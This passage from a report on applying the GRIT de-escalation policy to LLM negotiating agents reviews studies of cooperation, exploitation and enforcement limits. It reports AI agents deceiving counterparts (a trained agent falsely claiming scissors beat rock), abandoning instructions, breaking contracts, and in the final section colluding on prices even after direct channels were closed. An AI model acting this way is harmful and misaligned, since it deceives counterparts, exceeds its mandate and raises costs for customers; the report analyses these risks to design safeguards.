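1. **Detect a spiral.** The agent looks for a run of hostile moves in which each side's act follows the other's and is at least as harsh. One warning sign is a raised demand straight after a rebuff, as in the impasses over the shared road that Zhou and colleagues studied. The agent also checks for an ordinary cause, such as a failed payment or contradictory instructions.
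2. **Announce a small step.** Acme's agent sends the kind of announcement described earlier, with the release of a quarter of the money on Monday as its first step. Kydd's model implies that the step must cost something, or an exploiter would take it too.
3. **Carry it out.** The money goes out on Monday even if Bolt's agent has not replied. If Bolt cancels another shipment in the meantime, Acme's agent responds to that separately and in proportion.
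4. **Check the reply.** On a set date, the agent looks at whether shipments have resumed, whatever Bolt's agent has promised. The experiment by Shi and colleagues offers a simple format for this check: after each round, agents saw every player's announcement beside its actual move and gave each player a trust score from 1 to 5.
5. **Enlarge or withdraw.** If shipments have resumed, Acme's agent releases more money. If not, it returns to its earlier position, waits, and offers another small step. After a fixed number of unanswered steps, it stops and refers the dispute to a person.

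The first step cannot establish how Bolt's agent responds to friendly moves, because a long run of mutual hostility contains none. The concession will show how it responds to one, which is another reason to make the concession small.

Acme's managers also have to decide beforehand how much the agent may give away. Otherwise it could end the dispute by abandoning its instructions, as the agents that lost the programming-language contest did.

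### Instructions, training or code

The easiest way to give an agent the policy is to write it into the agent's instructions. Elbaum and Panter's simulated nations became much less hostile when their instructions asked them to think about de-escalation. But an agent can follow the wording of a rule without bargaining any better. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, required negotiating agents to state what they wanted in return for a concession before making each offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Changing the format alone can also make agents far less cooperative, so a policy that exists only in the instructions may stop working when someone edits the text around it.

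Training could make conciliation less dependent on wording, but the usual kind tends to make agents greedy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on the points they earned in three two-player games, and all of them became greedy. The researchers then tried Advantage Alignment, which also takes account of the opponent's results. It favours moves that help the opponent if the agent has recently done well and moves that hurt the opponent if the agent has done badly, so the agent learns to return both good and bad treatment.

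In one of the games, two players who value coins differently exchange messages and then divide the coins. Agents trained to maximise the players' combined points earned about 50 points a round with each other. Against a greedy agent they earned 17.5, while the greedy agent earned 50.6. Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against a greedy agent, which earned 30.0. Instructions to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in this game.

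Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family failed. The trained agents also reciprocate more than they conciliate. In the published example, the agent resumed cooperating after its opponent did. Two such agents stuck in mutual defection might each wait for the other to cooperate first.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) explores another option, adjusting a model's internal activations to change how it plays. It studies forgiveness among other behaviours, and its test cases distinguish an opponent that has only apologised from one that has cooperated for two rounds to rebuild trust. An agent following GRIT needs to make the same distinction.

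Ordinary code outside the model is the best place for the limits. A program can count unanswered offers, release money on the announced date, compare replies with delivery records and block any concession above the approved amount. The model can then write the messages and interpret the answers, while the code stops it from exceeding the limit, whether its own reasoning or a message from Bolt's agent leads it to try.

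Code can also control how much of the past the model reads. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play repeated games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the players could see. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 per cent of rounds when it could see the last two rounds and in 20.6 per cent when it could see the last 80. A long record keeps old retaliation in view, and the models tend to continue it.

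Replacing the record with an invented, cooperative one restored much of the cooperation, but an agent that reads a false record cannot detect exploitation. It would be safer to show the model only recent rounds and have the code keep the full count. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on reasoning about long-term benefits, which raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game, when it was given an 80-round history. But its partners were copies of the same model, so the result does not show how it would fare against an exploiter.

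Code that binds both parties can achieve more than code that restrains only one. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation six models achieved under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Single game, no help | 7% |
| Changing partners, with records of their past play | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
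| A mediator with published rules, to which players can delegate | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on each player's move | 80% |

The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs show why contracts work. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 2 points instead of 5, less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0, more than the 1 for also defecting. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

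But a contract needs the consent of both sides, and parties in a spiral may refuse to sign anything. A few unilateral steps could help them become willing to negotiate one.

### ALSO and the eviction dispute

A designer can also put GRIT in a strategy selector, a separate program that chooses which instruction to add to an agent's prompt at each turn. *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a selector with 12 instructions, one based on GRIT. This study is the closest to a direct test of GRIT in language model agents.

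The GRIT instruction briefly restates several of Osgood's rules, for use when a conversation is deadlocked or tense. Other instructions recommend tit-for-tat, making trades based on the two sides' different priorities, acknowledging the other side's view before disagreeing, or applying pressure by mentioning attractive alternatives.

At each turn, a small neural network uses a numerical summary of the conversation to predict how well each instruction would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The selector adds this prediction to 90 per cent of the instruction's previous score, so recent predictions count most. It then draws an instruction at random, and one that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. Another language model rates the result, and this rating is used to train the network but not the agent's own language model.

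Li and colleagues tested ALSO on Sotopia, a benchmark of role-played social situations. In one, Sophia wants her cousin's partner, Jasmine, to move out of her house, and Jasmine wants to stay. Without added strategies, Sophia kept insisting and Jasmine kept asking for another chance until time ran out. With ALSO, Sophia acknowledged Jasmine's efforts and suggested a short extension. Jasmine offered to start looking for another home at once and asked for a couple more weeks, and Sophia agreed.

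The dialogue is an ambiguous example of GRIT. The paper credits GRIT with eliciting the concession at this point, but the instruction printed beside Jasmine's offer recommends arrangements that give each side more of what it values most, the idea behind a different strategy on the list. Sophia had also already made the first concession, under the instruction about acknowledging the other side's view.

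On Sotopia's 14 hard scenarios, the average relationship score, which runs from −5 to 5, rose from 1.32 without strategies to 2.43 with ALSO. Agents' scores for achieving their own goals also rose, from 6.52 to 7.11 out of 10, so they did not improve the relationship simply by giving in. A rival selector with a matched set of strategies raised the relationship score to 2.16, about three-quarters of ALSO's gain, so having the strategies probably mattered more than how ALSO chose among them.

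These scores do not measure the effect of GRIT alone, because they reflect all 12 strategies, and another of the 12 also recommends an early unilateral concession. In a breakdown by strategy, GRIT had an average final reward of about 3.90, compared with 3.79 for no strategy and 4.00 for the two best. But the selector chose strategies to suit the conversation, so the averages come from different situations. Switching instructions at every turn also undermines GRIT, because an agent that announces a series of friendly steps at one turn may be told to apply pressure at the next.

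ALSO's results do not show whether GRIT resists exploitation either. In the main experiment both agents used the selector, and the ratings rewarded both for good relations. Jasmine gave up nothing by promising to look for a home, and the conversation ended before anyone could check whether she kept her promise. A direct test would assign agents at random to GRIT, tit-for-tat or no strategy, keep the assignment for the whole dispute, and include opponents programmed to take every concession.

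### Later tests of apologies and peace offers

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, came closer to testing a gesture that requires a sacrifice. They described the outcome of a previous prisoner's dilemma round to two copies of a model and let each decide whether to apologise. In one version, a player that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points. Both players saw the apologies and the compensation, then chose whether to cooperate. The table covers 30 games per model in which the player had just defected against a cooperator.

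| Model | Player offered compensation | Both players then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 games | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

In 17 of the Mistral games, the player that paid compensation then cooperated while the recipient defected, a clear case of exploitation. Claude pairs cooperated more often after an apology without compensation (9 of 16 games) than after one with it. The players chose whether to pay, so these differences do not show the effect of compensation. The transfers also never counted towards a final score, so the payer made no real sacrifice.

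Games that began with mutual defection are closer to a conflict spiral. In these games, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always returned to cooperation after apologies that carried no penalty. But both copies of the model almost always apologised, so neither had to de-escalate alone.

Peace offers did much worse in *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game between two models. Opponents accepted 3 of 46 ceasefire proposals and 1 of 14 peace proposals. Each side got 1 point for peace, while a victory earned 3. If a defeat was worth nothing, a side that thought its chance of winning was above one third had good reason to refuse, however clearly the other side announced a concession.

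### How often to offer and when to stop

The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give a rough idea of how to set the policy's limits. The calculation below is this report's own illustration, not an experimental result.

Two agents are defecting against each other, each earning 1 point a round. One announces that it will cooperate in the next round, does so, and keeps cooperating as long as the other does. If the other agent defects, the first goes back to defecting and makes a new offer s rounds after the last one.

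The other agent knows that the offer is coming, so it can reciprocate by cooperating in the same round. It then earns 3 points a round, or 3s points by the time the next offer would have come. If it defects instead, it earns 5 points, then 1 point in each of the s − 1 rounds before the next offer, for a total of s + 4. Reciprocating earns more when 3s > s + 4, or s > 2.

| Rounds between offers | Points for returning the offer | Points for taking it and waiting |
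|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |

Offers should therefore be at least three rounds apart. This matches the one-in-three limit on forgiveness, since a player who forgives a third of a constant defector's moves concedes once every three rounds on average.

Each offer that the opponent exploits leaves the first agent with 0 points for the round instead of 1, so a cap of m unanswered offers limits its loss to m points. But the opponent gains more than the agent loses. Over three unanswered offers, Acme's agent would lose 3 points and Bolt's agent would gain 12, compared with mutual defection. This matters if Bolt can use the gain in the next dispute.

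Even a pessimistic agent should usually offer to cooperate once. With ten rounds left, lasting cooperation would earn it 30 points instead of 10, while a failed offer would lose it 1 point. If p is the probability that the offer leads to lasting cooperation, the offer is worth making when 20p > 1 − p, so p must exceed 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

The chance of a lasting reply needed to justify an offer is 1/(2n + 1) with n rounds left, so it rises from about 7 per cent with seven rounds left to 11 per cent with four. Each refusal also makes a lasting reply look less likely. The agent should therefore make its first offer early and stop after a few refusals.

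### Where the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that neither side knows which round will be the last. If both know, the opponent can defect in that round without losing any later offers. The first agent can foresee this and defect too. Neither side then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same is true of every earlier round.

Knowing when an interaction will end changes how language models behave. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, telling agents when the game would end shifted conflict towards both sides attacking at once. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as a customer of cooperative suppliers, broke the contract in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the final payment after all the goods had arrived.

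Acme and Bolt could reduce this temptation by renewing their contract before the last delivery or by keeping the last payment small. *SODE* (2026) measures when the first defection occurs in each match and whether it comes earlier as agents gain experience. This measure could reveal the problem early.

An impatient opponent also has reason to take the 5 points. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w. Spacing offers three rounds apart deters exploitation only if w + w² is greater than 1, which means w must be above about 0.62. Spacing them four rounds apart lowers the minimum only to about 0.54, and no spacing works if w is below 0.5, even if the agent threatens never to make another offer.

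Models may not weigh the future in this way. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9, cooperation with a fixed partner in the prisoner's dilemma hardly changed. So an agent cannot assume its counterpart will cooperate more just because their contract is long.

Misread replies can leave even a patient opponent worse off for cooperating. Suppose Acme's agent makes an offer every three rounds and Bolt's agent cooperates in return, but Acme's agent misreads this as a defection and goes back to defecting. Bolt's agent earns 3 points in the first round, 0 in the second and 1 in the third, for a total of 4. It would have earned 7 by exploiting the offer, and 9 by cooperating if Acme's agent had read the reply correctly. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a correct reading is above 60 per cent.

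Models can confuse cooperation with defection. In one game run by Ufeoshi and colleagues, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection. A program that compares replies with bank and delivery records would catch some of these errors. Acme's agent should also ask about an apparent refusal before withdrawing.

### Opponents that try to exploit the policy

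An opponent could start a quarrel just to collect the concessions that end it. Under the example's payoffs, an opponent that does this and takes an offer every three rounds earns an average of 2.33 points a round, less than the 3 it would earn by staying at peace. In business, however, a concession may be money that the opponent keeps. If Acme's agent pays an extra $1,000 whenever Bolt's agent threatens to stop deliveries, Bolt's agent has a reason to keep making threats.

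The policy should therefore let the agent offer only to undo its own hostile acts, such as withholding a payment, and never to give something new in exchange for peace. The cap on concessions should also apply to each counterpart over a long period, so that a counterpart cannot get more concessions by starting another quarrel.

An opponent can also exploit the policy with empty promises. The agent can ignore promises until the other side acts on them, as the record of the deceptive Gemma agents suggests it should. An opponent is harder to deal with if it returns an offer, defects in the next round while the agent is still cooperating, and then waits for another offer. If the agent makes offers on a fixed three-round schedule, this opponent earns 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 points per cycle. Three rounds of mutual cooperation would also earn it 9, so it has no reason to stop.

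The remedy is to count the three rounds from the latest defection instead of the latest offer. Each cycle then lasts four rounds and earns the opponent 3 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 10 points, less than the 12 it would earn from four rounds of mutual cooperation. The conciliatory agent gets 5 points per cycle, 1 more than from four rounds of mutual defection.

A more patient exploiter could return every small step and betray a large one. To guard against this, the agent can risk no more on each step than it has already gained from cooperation. For example, five rounds of cooperation leave it 10 points better off than five rounds of mutual defection would. It could then lose up to 10 points on a bigger step and be no worse off than if it had never tried conciliation.

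Other opponents will learn the policy by trial and error. Piche and colleagues trained an agent to maximize only its own points in the coin game against the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and the agent began to exploit the model after about 50 training steps. Players with the better rock-paper-scissors hand valued the coins more, and the trained agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and gave up coins. An agent trained the same way against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned the most points.

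A conciliation policy should have the same property, so that an opponent that learns the policy also learns to cooperate. In the simple game, spacing offers at least three rounds apart achieves this, and Acme's agent could safely tell Bolt's agent its timetable for making them. It should still keep other facts private, such as how urgently Acme needs the parts, because Bolt's agent could use those facts to hold out for a one-sided peace.

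### When peace harms other people

Some conflicts benefit people outside them. An agent looking for conflict spirals would detect a price war, because each seller answers a rival's price cut with an equal or deeper one. The sellers lose money, but their customers pay less.

In the pricing experiment mentioned earlier, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price. All the agents had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

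Ending the price war therefore meant collusion. If competition would have held the price at 11 and the agreement raises it to 15, every customer pays 4 more per item, while the sellers' agents can record the agreement as a successful de-escalation. GRIT is well suited to collusion because a seller could announce a small price rise, carry it out where rivals can check it, invite them to follow, and cut its price again if they don't.

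The problem extends beyond Anthropic's models. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* put three buyers and three sellers in a simulated auction with an optional message channel and told each to maximise its profit. Models from every major developer formed cartels, although their instructions did not suggest it. OpenAI's o3 rated the games for anti-competitive conduct, and the share scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. These figures depend on o3's judgement, but many of the messages are explicit, including proposals to set minimum prices and take turns winning.

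Closing the message channel may not be enough to prevent collusion. Anthropic's agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board after losing every direct way to communicate. In the auction, some sellers that could no longer message each other made private arrangements with buyers to shut out rival sellers.

A designer therefore has to check whether a peace offer would harm third parties before allowing an agent to make it. Acme and Bolt can settle a late payment without raising anyone else's costs, but Bolt and a rival supplier cannot agree to stop undercutting each other without harming Acme. The code that limits concessions could permit offers about payments, deliveries and access to shared systems, and block any offer to a competitor about prices, customers or output. Agents can also collude without making offers, by watching public prices, so someone would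 still have to monitor prices.
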